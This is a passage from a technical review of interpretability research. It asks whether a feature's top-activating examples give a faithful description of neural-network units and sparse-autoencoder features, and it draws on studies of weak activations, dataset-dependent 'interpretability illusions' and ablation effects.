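Templeton and colleagues offer five possible explanations, and each has a different consequence for someone writing a description.

One interpretation is that activation represents the model's confidence that a concept is present. In that case "Golden Gate Bridge" could be the right description, and the weak activations would be mostly wrong guesses. This seems plausible for an ambiguous mention of a bridge. It fits Arabic script less well, because a token's script is evident from the input, although activation might instead represent confidence that more Arabic is coming.

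The second is that a feature is strongly active on central examples of a concept and weakly active on related ideas. The third is that the description is slightly wrong, and the error is clearer at low activations. In both cases, a better description could cover more of the range. For example, "San Francisco landmarks, especially the Golden Gate Bridge" is longer but might fit many examples the short version misses.

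The other two explanations are that the SAE failed to separate the model's concepts cleanly and that the concepts interfere with one another inside the model itself. In either case, the weak activations could be a mixture that no sensible description would fit, so rewording the description might not help. A better SAE might help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

Bricken and colleagues suggest that the direction an SAE learns may be at a slight angle to the ideal one. Strong examples of the concept would still activate the feature strongly, but some unrelated inputs would activate it weakly. Their results also include some indirect evidence for such an error. They trained a second model on the same data from a different random starting point, trained an SAE on that model and looked for a matching Arabic feature. The activations of the two features had a correlation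 of 0.91, but the second feature was more specific at activations between 0 and 1. If the weak off-topic activations came only from the nature of the concept, the two features should have been equally specific, so at least some of the difference must come from chance in training the model or the SAE.

Kissane and colleagues add that an SAE can have too few features. The one they studied in most detail had about 16,000, for a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. They expect the model to use many more concepts than the SAE has features, and a concept without its own feature may appear as a combination of several other features. Each of those features would then be active on something its description doesn't mention.

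### When the test is wrong

Low specificity can also be an artefact of the test. A program that recognises a concept is usually stricter or cruder than the concept itself, so it may mark an activation as an error even though the concept is present.

Bricken and colleagues found that their test for DNA made a feature look less specific at lower activations than it was. The test accepted only strings made up of the letters A, T, C and G, and it rejected many of the tokens on which the feature was weakly active. When they read a set of random examples, the text was DNA in all but two of the cases where the feature and the test disagreed. The test had rejected, for instance, a space between "TGG" and "AGT", and the characters that introduce a sequence, where the feature was helping the model predict the DNA that followed.

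Kissane and colleagues had a similar problem in 2024 with SAEs trained on the output of attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. One feature in a two-layer model helps continue a repeated phrase. If "board" followed "black" earlier in a text and "black" appears again, the feature is active on the second "black" and makes the model more likely to predict "board" next. Researchers call this kind of copying induction, and models do it often.

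Kissane and colleagues wrote a simple program to detect the pattern, in which a token is followed by "board" and then by the same token again. Above the weakest activations, the feature was mostly active where the program found the pattern. At lower activations, there were many apparent false positives, in which the feature was active but the program found no pattern. When Kissane and colleagues read those with medium activations, they found looser versions of the pattern that the program had missed. They also blame the small dictionary and interference, and don't claim that the looser versions account for all the false positives.

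A feature's apparent misses can also be artefacts of the program used to detect its pattern. In a million tokens, Kissane and colleagues found 68 cases where the program detected the pattern but the feature was inactive. They checked all 68 by hand and concluded that "board" was clearly not the word to predict, often because another word was more likely to be repeated.

Kissane and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't depend on the text-matching program. They calculated how much of a feature's activation came from each earlier token, which is possible in an attention layer. Across 10 million tokens, earlier instances of "board" accounted for most of the variation in these contributions, and for over 99.9% of it when they kept only activations above 5. For a feature that responds to questions beginning with "Which", that word explained more than half of the variation overall and more than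 95% for activations above 2. So these features really are less specific at lower activations, even if the text-matching programs exaggerate the drop.

Testing errors can also make weak activations seem to fit a description better than they do, if the description is vague or the judge is lenient. Because tests can err in either direction, a low score at weak activations is a reason to read some of the examples, as Bricken et al. and Kissane et al. did, before attributing the score to the feature.

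### Wider samples of images

In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) proposed a method for automatically naming the units of an image network. It uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a word matches a picture, and in practice it bases each name on the 100 images that activate the unit most strongly. In an appendix, they checked how well the names fit images with weaker activations. They took the most interpretable units from several layers of two networks and drew random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of each unit's activations.

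The names generally fitted the images from the top 0.1%. In the two wider samples, many images showed things only slightly related to the name. Names for colours and other simple concepts still fitted these samples better than names for complex concepts did.

Even the top 5% is far from a typical activation for a unit that is active on much of the data, so the rest of the range may well be worse. However, Oikarinen and Weng point out that their data contained few images of each complex concept, and this alone could produce much of the drop. Suppose 200 of 100,000 images show kayaks. The top 1% is 1,000 images, so even a perfect kayak detector would have at least 800 images without kayaks in that sample. Colours are common enough to avoid this problem, so the difference between colours and objects may reflect the data more than the units.

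The same caution applies to the supposed object detectors that Gale and colleagues examined in 2020. The top 60 images for the butterfly unit described earlier didn't represent even Monarchs well, because about 95% of the Monarchs in the data activated it less strongly.

For each unit, Gale and colleagues also looked for the category and activation threshold that best separated images of that category from all the others. Most Monarch images were above the butterfly unit's best threshold, but roughly 99% of the images above it were of something else. For every one of the thousands of units they analysed in AlexNet, at least 96% of the images above the best threshold were from other categories.

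These figures look bad in large part because Monarchs were rare, making up only 0.17% of the photographs. If a unit exceeded its threshold on every Monarch and on only 1% of the other images, that 1% would still be about 7,200 images, and 85% of the images above the threshold would be false alarms. Gale and colleagues' result is a good reason not to call these units butterfly detectors, but it doesn't show that they are unrelated to butterflies. The butterfly unit was more than five times as likely to be active on a Monarch as on an image chosen at random.

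They also examined units in two newer networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, that another method had identified as bus detectors. Those units were no more selective than the ones in AlexNet. But none of the three had a single kind of object in more than 75% of its top 60 images, so they aren't further cases of units with consistent top images but mixed responses across the wider range of activations.

Mid-range activations can also reveal a mistake that doesn't show in the top examples. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a small network to recognise white squares, ovals and hearts on a black background. They biased the training images so that squares tended to be on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. In the version they analysed most closely, position correctly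 indicated shape in about 60% of the images.

They then ranked images by the network's output for "square". The top six were all large squares of similar size, with no sign of a preference for the left. They also took six random images from around the point where the output changed from positive to negative. Three weren't squares, but all three were on the left. The other three were squares, and only one was on the left. So the network was treating position as partial evidence of shape, and another shape on the left could score about as well as a square elsewhere.

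Six images are a small sample. If position had no effect and each third of the picture were equally likely, three shapes would all be on the left about one time in 27. But O'Mahony and colleagues knew the bias was there because they had created it, and they report the same pattern at other strengths of bias. The network's accuracy wouldn't have revealed the problem, because a bias of this strength slightly improved its results on unbiased test images.

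Unlike most of the features discussed so far, the "square" output was explicitly trained, so its intended meaning was known. The description "square" matched that meaning but left out a shortcut the network had learned. O'Mahony and colleagues then used mid-range images from two sets of real photographs to retrain networks that had learned similar shortcuts. The retrained networks did better on images where the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

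### How common are severe cases?

There is good evidence that specificity usually falls as activation weakens. Automatic tests, human ratings, a language model used as a judge and calculations of where activations came from all show this pattern, and these methods have different weaknesses. There is much less evidence about how often the drop is so large that a feature's description fails for most of the inputs that activate it.

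These results are hard to generalize mainly because researchers chose most of the features. Bricken and colleagues picked concepts that were easy to test for, Templeton and colleagues picked four features with straightforward interpretations, and Oikarinen and Weng sampled the most interpretable units. Ordinary features are not necessarily worse, because the chosen features had unusually clear top examples, which left more room for their weaker activations to fit the pattern less well. If a feature's top 20 examples show no clear pattern, they can't mislead researchers in this way.

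Templeton and colleagues also applied their rating scale to randomly chosen SAE features and neurons, and found that the SAE features were significantly more specific. Top examples are therefore probably more misleading for neurons overall, but comparing averages doesn't show what share of features they seriously misrepresent.

Kissane and colleagues come closest to an estimate. Two of them inspected 30 randomly chosen features from each of their SAEs, looking at each feature's top 20 examples and at random examples from lower activation ranges. They aimed to count a feature as interpretable only if they saw a clear pattern in both sets. On average, about 80% of features passed across the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, and 66% passed in the one layer they tested of the larger Gemma-2B. With only 30 features, the 95% confidence interval for Gemma runs from 47% to 83%.

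A feature should have failed this test if its top 20 examples were consistent but its weaker activations were unrelated to them. If the raters applied the test strictly, at most about a fifth of the features in GPT-2 Small have misleading top examples. The share is probably smaller, since some features would have failed for having no clear pattern at any activation level. But the raters saw which examples were the strongest, and they had no fixed limit on how many weak examples could be off topic. Kissane and colleagues call the "board" feature "genuinely monosemantic" despite its many apparent false positives at low activations, which they attribute to mundane causes. By that standard, a feature could pass even if most of the inputs that activate it didn't fit its description.

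## How far does the result depend on the data searched?

Most of the studies of weaker activations looked at one dataset at a time. But top examples depend both on which dataset someone chose and on how a program ranked the inputs in it. Sampling weaker activations can correct for the ranking, but not for inputs missing from the dataset.

Even a "typical activation" depends on the choice of data. Arabic script would make up none of the tokens that activate Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature in a corpus with no Arabic, and nearly all of them in a collection of Arabic newspapers, although the feature would be the same.

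The choice of dataset can also change which concept makes up most of the top examples. When 5% of the two-concept feature's 10,000 active inputs were examples of A, A made up about 97% of the top 20. Suppose A is 25 times rarer in another dataset, at about 0.2% of 10,000 active inputs. The top 20 then begin at an activation of about 6.3, and only about 12% of them are examples of A. Someone reading them would see two or three examples of A and describe the feature as B.

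Real datasets can differ greatly in how often they show the same thing. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared two collections of labelled photographs that researchers use to explain image models. Dogs appeared in 12.0% of the images in Pascal and 0.5% of those in ADE20k.

### The BERT illusion

The best-known demonstration is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). It examined neurons in the final layer of the smaller standard version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers searched four datasets separately: questions from the website Quora, the question-answering dataset QNLI, Wikipedia and a collection of books. Annotators read the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly in each dataset and described any pattern they found.

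Neuron 221 appeared to detect song titles in one dataset and something unrelated in another. Anyone who had searched only one of those datasets would have found a clear pattern and had no reason to look further. The annotators found an average of about 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues use the term "interpretability illusion" for cases where a neuron seems to encode one simple concept but actually encodes something far more complex.

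One of the three explanations they considered is that each dataset contains only a narrow, idiosyncratic sample of possible English sentences. If so, sentences from different datasets should occupy different parts of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in one dataset should have few close counterparts in another.

Another explanation is that BERT's activation space is locally coherent, meaning that similar sentences lie close together. Addresses on a map are a rough analogy. The ten northernmost addresses in a country are probably all in one or two towns, and so are the ten westernmost, so the residents of each group may well have a lot in common. If the northernmost town is a fishing village, "north" still doesn't mean "fishing village", since the northernmost addresses in another country might be in a mining town.

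Researchers can test this by looking at the top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons. If those sentences also share a pattern, then a pattern in a neuron's top sentences is weak evidence that the neuron represents a concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same illusion for combinations of neurons.

The remaining possibility is annotator error, since people can find a theme in almost any ten sentences. A natural control would give annotators sentences chosen without regard to neuron activations and count how often they still report a pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to narrow datasets and the geometry of BERT's activation space.

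The first two explanations are complementary. Local coherence makes the top examples resemble one another, and the choice of dataset determines which group of similar sentences activates the feature most strongly.

### Pool tables or horses?

Ramaswamy and colleagues found something similar in an image model trained to recognise scenes. They used NetDissect, a method that labels a neuron with the concept whose marked regions best overlap the regions where the neuron is highly active. They labelled 123 neurons using two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, and 60 of the neurons received very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

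Some disagreements between datasets are only differences in vocabulary. Neuron 386, for example, was labeled "autobus" in one dataset and "bus" in the other. But vocabulary can't explain why neuron 257 was labeled "tent" in ADE20k and "bus" in Pascal, because ADE20k had a label for buses too.

These neurons could be polysemantic, with each dataset revealing a different concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this by scoring each neuron against the label it had received from the other dataset. The score was usually below 0.04, the method's threshold for a match. This is evidence against most of the neurons responding strongly to both concepts, but it isn't conclusive, because the score measures overlap. A rare concept can score low even if the neuron responds to every example of it.

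Some of the labels were also weak to begin with. "Tent" scored 0.042 for neuron 257, barely above the threshold, while "bus" scored 0.279. A method that must choose from a fixed list will sometimes pick the best of several poor options, and such a choice is especially likely to change with the data.

### How close does a sample get to the strongest image?

A small or narrow dataset may not contain anything close to a feature's strongest input. This matters to neuroscientists, who can usually show an animal only 100 to 10,000 images while recording from a neuron.

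Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, simulated searches of limited data using CaffeNet, a version of the AlexNet image network. They drew n random images from the 1,431,167 in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and divided a unit's highest activation in the sample by its highest activation in all of ImageNet. A score of 1 meant that the sample contained an image that activated the unit as strongly as any in the collection. Their 2019 preprint, *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, gives results for about 100 units in each of four layers.

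The scores were typically well below 1 and grew roughly with the logarithm of n, so each tenfold increase in images raised them by a similar amount. For a unit trained to recognise goldfish, the highest activation among 10,000 random images was 30.67, compared with 40.55 in ImageNet. Searching 143 times as many images raised the maximum by only about a third.

Xiao and Kreiman also drew the same total number of images from only ten of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Maximum activations in the later layers were significantly lower than when they sampled from all the categories. They suggest that ten categories contain too little variety for units that respond to complex, high-level content.

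Lack of variety is probably the more serious problem for someone writing a description. The strongest of the 10,000 random images were goldfish photographs, so that sample would have given the right label despite missing the strongest image overall. Ten randomly chosen categories have only a 1% chance of including goldfish. Without that category, the strongest images would probably show something else, and adding more images from the same categories wouldn't help much.

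ImageNet doesn't contain the strongest possible image either. XDream, the system that Xiao and Kreiman were testing, generates images and repeatedly modifies the ones that activate a unit most. After 10,000 attempts, it had produced an image with an activation of 72.42 for the goldfish unit, about 1.8 times that of the best photograph. The maximum in a dataset is therefore only the maximum among the inputs collected, though a generated image like this one may be even less typical than the top photographs.

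### Testing the whole vocabulary

Researchers studying language models can look beyond a corpus by constructing inputs. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, on 255,994 tokens from its vocabulary, one at a time. They compared the results with the examples stored on Neuronpedia, which came from a search of 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each.

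One feature had 45 stored examples, most of them centred on the English word "the". The vocabulary test found 22 tokens that activated the feature, none of which appeared in the stored examples. The strongest was "InThe", with an activation of 40.25. Others included the Italian words "nei", "nella" and "nel", which all mean "in the", and related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. Someone explaining the feature from the stored examples alone would have had no reason to mention location or other languages.

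It isn't clear which of the two selections removed these tokens. Liu and colleagues point out that the tokens may occur in the corpus but be missing from the stored examples. They also found that the description "Italian prepositional articles" passed their tests perfectly, because the feature was active on text written to fit the description and inactive on similar text written to fall outside it. But those tests don't measure how much of the feature's activity the description covers, and the description leaves out "the".

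A list of isolated tokens also has gaps. Another feature was inactive on every token in the vocabulary test, but when Liu and colleagues put "Despite" before each token, 39 of them activated it, including "soundness" and "flawless". Across 100 features, descriptions that started from Neuronpedia's examples ended up scoring slightly better than those that started from single tokens, at 91.4% against 88.5%. Testing the vocabulary therefore seems more useful as a supplement to a corpus than as a replacement.

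### Does a diverse dataset solve the problem?

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that their work may avoid the BERT illusion for two reasons. They searched the Pile, a large mix of code, books, academic writing and other text. They also studied only "next-token neurons", which help the model predict a particular token because their output weights closely match it. They expected these neurons to behave more consistently than the general neurons in BERT.

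For each neuron, they took the 20 prompts with the highest activations out of 10,000, shortened them, and discarded any that were still too long. They then analysed which attention heads had activated the neuron on those prompts. As evidence of diversity, they took 50 neuron-head pairs and counted how many parts of the Pile each pair's prompts came from. Every set of prompts came from at least two parts, four sets came from exactly two, and the median was four parts.

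This is some evidence against the most extreme kind of dataset accident, but spanning two parts is a weak test, since nineteen prompts could come from one part and only one from another. It would also help to know how many parts 20 randomly chosen prompts would cover.

The argument from the type of neuron is stronger in one respect, because Neo and colleagues identified each neuron's token from the model's weights, so the choice of text couldn't have affected it. But the weights show which token a neuron promotes, and the contexts that activate it could still differ between datasets. Neo and colleagues didn't search several datasets separately and compare the patterns, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did. They acknowledged that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations only in certain contexts, and they left weaker activations to future work.

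Searching diverse data can show that a description of a neuron is too narrow, but pooling datasets into a single ranking can hide this. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 10 on song titles in one dataset and 8 on an unrelated pattern in another. In a combined ranking, song titles could fill the whole list of top examples. Searching the datasets separately would reveal both patterns.

### Domain-specific feature or accident of the dataset?

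A description can be correct even if it changes with the dataset. The Arabic feature is specific to one kind of text, and a search of English novels would find only its weak, off-topic activations. The "song titles" description, by contrast, may fit the top sentences mainly because of what else was or wasn't in the dataset. Both features would get different descriptions from different datasets, so we can't distinguish the two cases from the disagreement alone.

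A better test varies the concept and the domain independently. For "song titles", this means finding or writing sentences with and without song titles, both in the style of the original dataset and in other styles, while keeping length and other content as similar as possible. The results could be interpreted as follows.

| Inputs | What activation would suggest |
|---|---|
| Concept present, original domain | The description fits at least the data it came from |
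| Concept present, other domains | The description also holds outside that data |
| Concept absent, original domain | The feature may respond to the domain itself |
| Concept absent, other domains | The feature also responds to something the description omits |

A feature that is active only in the first row is specific to the concept within that domain, and its description should mention both the concept and the domain. If a feature is about equally active in all four rows, its description is probably an artifact of the dataset.

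This test needs a second sample from the original dataset as a control, because any two samples will differ somewhat. Van der Ben and colleagues reasoned similarly when they compared explanation scores across corpora. A difference between general text and GitHub code could reflect real specialisation, but scores for individual features also disagreed between the Pile and C4, both general collections of web text. They attribute that disagreement to sampling noise.

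Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, ran a careful version of the test in the second row. Serbian has two native scripts, Latin and Cyrillic, and a program can convert text between them without losing anything, so the script can be changed while the language, wording and meaning stay fixed. Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma 3 27B, a larger open model.

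Karne tested SAE features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose Neuronpedia labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes". Karne measured how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence. In layer 53 of 62, they were inactive on 7.3% of English paraphrases, 15.4% of the original Russian sentences, 25.6% of the Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6% of those in Cyrillic. In layer 16, the Serbian rates were almost equal, at 20.8% for Latin script and 21.3% for Cyrillic.

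The difference between the scripts can't come from meaning, so these features are partly specific to the form of the text, and their labels omit this. Karne manually checked a sample and found the labels largely accurate for the features' own top examples, so rereading them wouldn't have exposed the problem, which is a failure of sensitivity rather than specificity.

The gap between English and Serbian is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Karne chose features that were active on one English and one Russian version of a sentence, so they are more likely to be active on other versions in those languages. Karne therefore treats the Serbian miss rates as upper bounds. This bias doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, because Karne didn't use Serbian text in either script to choose the features. Karne suggests drawing top examples from several languages when writing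 labels, but hasn't tested whether this would produce better labels.

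## Do the weaker activations matter to the model?

Weak activations may often be off topic, but a description can reasonably ignore them if they hardly change what the model does. Bricken and colleagues make this argument about their Arabic feature. Templeton and colleagues make it about Claude 3 Sonnet, saying they are "not too concerned" about low specificity at very weak activations because the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour.

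The argument is strongest for the one-layer model. A language model finishes by computing a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and then turns the logits into probabilities. In a one-layer model, a feature with activation f adds approximately f × v to a token's logit, where v is a fixed number for that feature and token, so doubling the activation doubles the contribution. This is approximate because the model also rescales its internal activity before computing the logits. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script, especially where the feature had been more active. But the feature also helped at about half its highest activation.

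A weak activation can change the model's prediction more than a strong one, even if it changes the logits less, when the model is unsure what comes next. Suppose a weak activation adds 0.5 to a token's logit in one context, and a strong one adds 5 in another. If the token's probability would otherwise be 50% in the first context and 99% in the second, the weak activation raises it to 62%, while the strong one raises it only to 99.99%.

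In a deeper model, later layers process a feature's contribution before it reaches the logits. Bricken and colleagues still expect larger activations to have larger effects, partly because such models contain many roughly linear paths to the output, but they say they have no "watertight argument" for this. They note that the relationship must hold for sufficiently small activations, by continuity, but this doesn't establish how small an activation has to be before a researcher can ignore it.

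### Strong effects on a few inputs

If every unit of activation has the same effect, the strongest inputs have the largest individual effects, but they can still account for very little of the total effect.

Take the two-concept feature again, with 10,000 active inputs, of which 5% are A and 95% are B. Its top 20 activations average about 12.6, compared with 1.1 for all active inputs, so the top 20 have on average more than 11 times the effect of an average active input. Together, though, they account for only about 2.3% of the total effect, while B inputs, which hardly appear among them, account for 86%.

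A would account for most of the effect only if the effect grew much faster than the activation. A's share would rise from 14% to 32% if the effect were proportional to the square of the activation, and to 59% if it were proportional to the cube. Showing that larger activations have larger effects is therefore not enough to defend the use of top examples. Weak activations must also have almost no effect, or be too few to matter.

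The activation-weighted plot mentioned earlier is good evidence that Bricken and colleagues described the Arabic feature correctly. But the plot uses the feature's whole range of activations, so it doesn't justify describing other features from their top examples alone.

### Removing neurons one at a time

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how a neuron's effect is spread across its inputs. They used ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and 50,000 ImageNet photographs. A "neuron" here is a channel, which has a value at each of many locations in an image, so they ranked the images by the channel's average value. They then set one channel at a time to zero and recorded how the network's output changed on every image.

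They defined the impact of a neuron on image x as

I(x) = (ΔA(x) − ΔL(x)) / 2.

Here ΔA is the accuracy on that image with the neuron minus the accuracy without it, divided by the total number of images the full network classifies correctly. ΔL is the same difference for the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts the right label, divided by the total loss. A positive impact means the neuron helped.

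Their main measure, Top Impact, adds up the absolute value of I(x) over the images that activate the neuron most strongly and divides it by the sum over all images. If every image mattered equally, the top 10% of images would have a Top Impact of 10%. The averages were:

| Images included, strongest first | First layer | Last group of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
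| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The first row matches MILAN, which describes a neuron from its top 15 images. The second matches Oikarinen and Weng's earlier method, CLIP-Dissect.

Strong activations did matter more per image. Across all layers, an image in the top 0.2% had about 7.6 times the average impact, while one in the bottom half had a little under half the average. But 98.5% of the total impact came from images outside the top 0.2%. The strongest images accounted for a larger share of the impact in later layers, where neurons tend to respond to more complex things, so top examples are probably a better guide there. They are still a poor guide, since the top 2% of images accounted for only about 14% of the impact in the last group of layers.

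Two choices in the method may make the impact look more evenly spread than it is. Top Impact uses absolute values, so small changes on ordinary images add up even when half of them help the network and half hurt it. The method also sets the channel to zero, which may be an unusual value for a channel that is active on most images. Setting it to its average value instead would barely change images with near-average activations, so more of the total would come from the extremes. Still, changing either choice seems unlikely to raise the 1.5% to a majority.

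### Snow at the top, dogs below

Oikarinen and Weng divided the activation range of neuron 136 into eight bands of equal width and counted the categories of image in each. The highest bands mostly contained images of snow and skiing, while lower bands, which held many more images, contained dogs and similar animals. Methods that used only the top images described the snow and missed the dogs. By contrast, neuron 140 responded to birds across its range, with different kinds of bird at different levels.

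Top Impact is an average over many neurons, so it doesn't measure how much of neuron 136's effect comes from dogs. To measure that, we would have to add up the neuron's impact on the dog images separately.

Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts instead of a single concept. The predicted activation on image x is

s(x) = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + …

where P(c|x) is the probability that concept c is in the image, and each w is a weight. The formula for neuron 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. Image labels can supply the probabilities, or a model that matches images with text can estimate them. A program then adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, until another one no longer improves the prediction enough. It fits the weights to images from the whole range of activations, so ordinary images affect the description too.

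Oikarinen and Weng tested the better version of this method on images they hadn't used for fitting. Its predictions of ResNet-50 activations had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real ones, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.09 for MILAN. They also adapted the OpenAI test that replaces real activations with predicted ones, on which a perfect description scores 1. Their descriptions averaged 0.07, compared with 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect.

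This is a large relative improvement, but a score of 0.07 means that even these descriptions missed most of what the neurons did. Some of the improvement may come from describing each neuron with several concepts, while the older methods gave only one description. A fairer test of the value of weaker activations would compare two weighted sums with the same number of concepts, one fitted to the top images and the other to images from the whole activation range.

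### Labelling each range separately

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) gives a neuron several descriptions, one for each range of its activations. Most of its experiments use ResNet-18, a small network, trained to recognise scenes.

Their program groups a neuron's nonzero activations into five bands of similar values. For each band, it searches for a combination of up to three concepts, such as "A OR B" or "A AND NOT B". It chooses the combination whose labelled regions in the images best overlap the regions where the neuron's activation falls in that band. One neuron responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different bands.

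Some of La Rosa and colleagues' results support ignoring the weakest activations. In a sample of 128 neurons, 93% of the lowest bands and 37% of the second-lowest received vague labels such as "black OR blue OR grey", while almost none of the top three bands did. The program gave the same kind of label to untrained networks, so the researchers conclude that neurons don't recognise specific concepts in the two lowest bands.

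They then tested whether each band affected the network's decisions by masking the activations in it and counting how often the predicted scene changed.

| Activations masked | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Band 1 (weakest) | 9.7% |
| Band 2 | 12.9% |
| Band 3 | 12.3% |
| Band 4 | 11.6% |
| Band 5 (strongest) | 13.8% |
| Top 0.5% only | 12.9% |

Masking any of the middle bands changed predictions almost as often as masking the strongest band. Even the weakest band had about 70% as much effect as the strongest, although most of its labels were meaningless. An activation can therefore affect the output without corresponding to a concept anyone can name.

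The last row is more favourable to top examples. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed as many predictions as masking all of band 2, which probably contains far more activations. So each strong activation probably matters much more than each weak one, as in ResNet-50. La Rosa and colleagues also counted every changed prediction, whether the new prediction was right or wrong. Some changes may have come simply from disturbing the network, and masking equal numbers of randomly chosen activations would help separate these changes from the effect of a particular band.

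### Would SAE features behave the same way?

These results may not carry over to SAE features, because SAE features are inactive on most inputs. Setting a feature to zero has no effect if it is already zero. For a feature active on one token in 3,500, the top 0.03% of all tokens would include every token on which it is active, and therefore all of its effect. By contrast, the top 0.03% of images accounted for only 0.3% of the effect of a ResNet-50 neuron.

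A fair comparison would rank only the active tokens. SAE features could still differ from ordinary neurons, because training penalises an SAE for its activations. A weak activation should remain only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. SAE features might therefore have fewer useless weak activations than ordinary neurons, although a better reconstruction doesn't necessarily improve the model's predictions.

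Recent experiments show that activation size is an unreliable guide to a feature's effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports an experiment on tasks that a language model learns from examples in its prompt, using only questions the model had answered correctly. Setting nine selected features to zero at the end of the prompt reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Zeroing random sets of nine features that were active about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average. However, this experiment compares different features, so it doesn't show whether a single feature's weak activations matter less than its strong ones.

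*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* comes closer to answering that question. The researchers took the 50 top examples for each selected feature and suppressed the feature only at its most active location, which had almost no effect on the image classifier. Suppressing the feature everywhere in the image had a larger effect, so the strongest location accounted for only a small part of the total effect. But the total effect was also small, and the suppression never changed the predicted class, so this is weak evidence about features that matter more to the classifier.

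Part of the difficulty is that a feature's effect depends on the context as well as on its activation. Let z be the activation and Γ the amount by which some measured output changes per unit of activation at that point in the text. The average change from setting the feature to zero is then

−E[zΓ] = −E[z]E[Γ] − Cov(z, Γ),

where E is an average over all inputs and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the feature tends to be more active where the output is more sensitive to it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the sizes of the two terms. The ratio of the second to the first is

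|correlation of z and Γ| × CV(z) × CV(Γ),

where CV is the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean. A feature that is rarely active has a very large CV. If it is active on one token in 3,500, always with the same activation, its CV is about 59. Suppose Γ has a CV of 1. A correlation of only 0.05 would then make the second term about three times as large as the first. For rare features, whether the model is sensitive in the right places can therefore matter more than the average activation and the average sensitivity.

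Effects can also change abruptly when researchers trace them from one SAE feature to another. TopK SAEs keep only a fixed number of the largest values for each token and set the rest to zero, so a small change in the model's activity can move a later feature across the cutoff. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that setting one feature to zero changed which later features were active in 74% to 89% of cases, across five pairs of publicly available TopK SAEs. Milder changes to the earlier feature did so less often. When a feature crossed the cutoff, its activation typically changed 5.7 to 10.1 times as much as the underlying score. These jumps happen in the SAE rather than in the model, whose own activity may hardly have changed, but they mean that a small cause can have a large effect in a diagram of connected features.

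### Setting weak activations to zero

If weak activations don't matter, deleting them should do little harm. Templeton and colleagues say that setting activations below a threshold to zero can make features more specific without substantially worsening the SAE's reconstruction. JumpReLU SAEs have a built-in threshold, which they learn during training. They leave values above it unchanged and set the rest to zero (*Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, 2026).

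*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) recommends a minimum activation when examining features because weakly activating inputs usually have little similarity to the pattern the feature detects. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) keeps only text with activations above 15 and describes the choice of threshold as a trade-off between how many interpretable features remain and how interpretable they are. Both papers give reasons to expect clearer examples above a threshold, but neither shows that the model would predict equally well without the activations below it.

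A forum post, *Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, describes a more direct test on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The researchers replaced the activity at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction, removed weak activations from the SAE, and measured how well the model still predicted text. They tried four rules for deciding what to remove:

- the smallest activations on each token
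- activations below a percentage of the feature's own maximum
- the lowest percentiles of each feature's activations
- activations below a single threshold for all features

The single threshold worked best. It halved the average number of active features per token and increased the model's prediction loss by about 0.08, which makes the correct next token about 8% less likely on average (geometric mean). The weaker half of the activations therefore had a fairly modest but not negligible effect.

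The researchers removed weak activations to test whether they were just noise in the model's activity. Both the reconstruction and the predictions got worse, whereas removing noise should have worsened only the reconstruction. But this test removed weak activations from many features at once, in a single small model. It doesn't measure what share of any one feature's effect comes from its weak activations, and for some features they may well be useless.

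A threshold removes weak activations from the SAE, but the corresponding activity remains in the original model, where it can still affect the output. Ignoring that activity gives a clearer set of features but an incomplete account of the model.

### Steering and alarms

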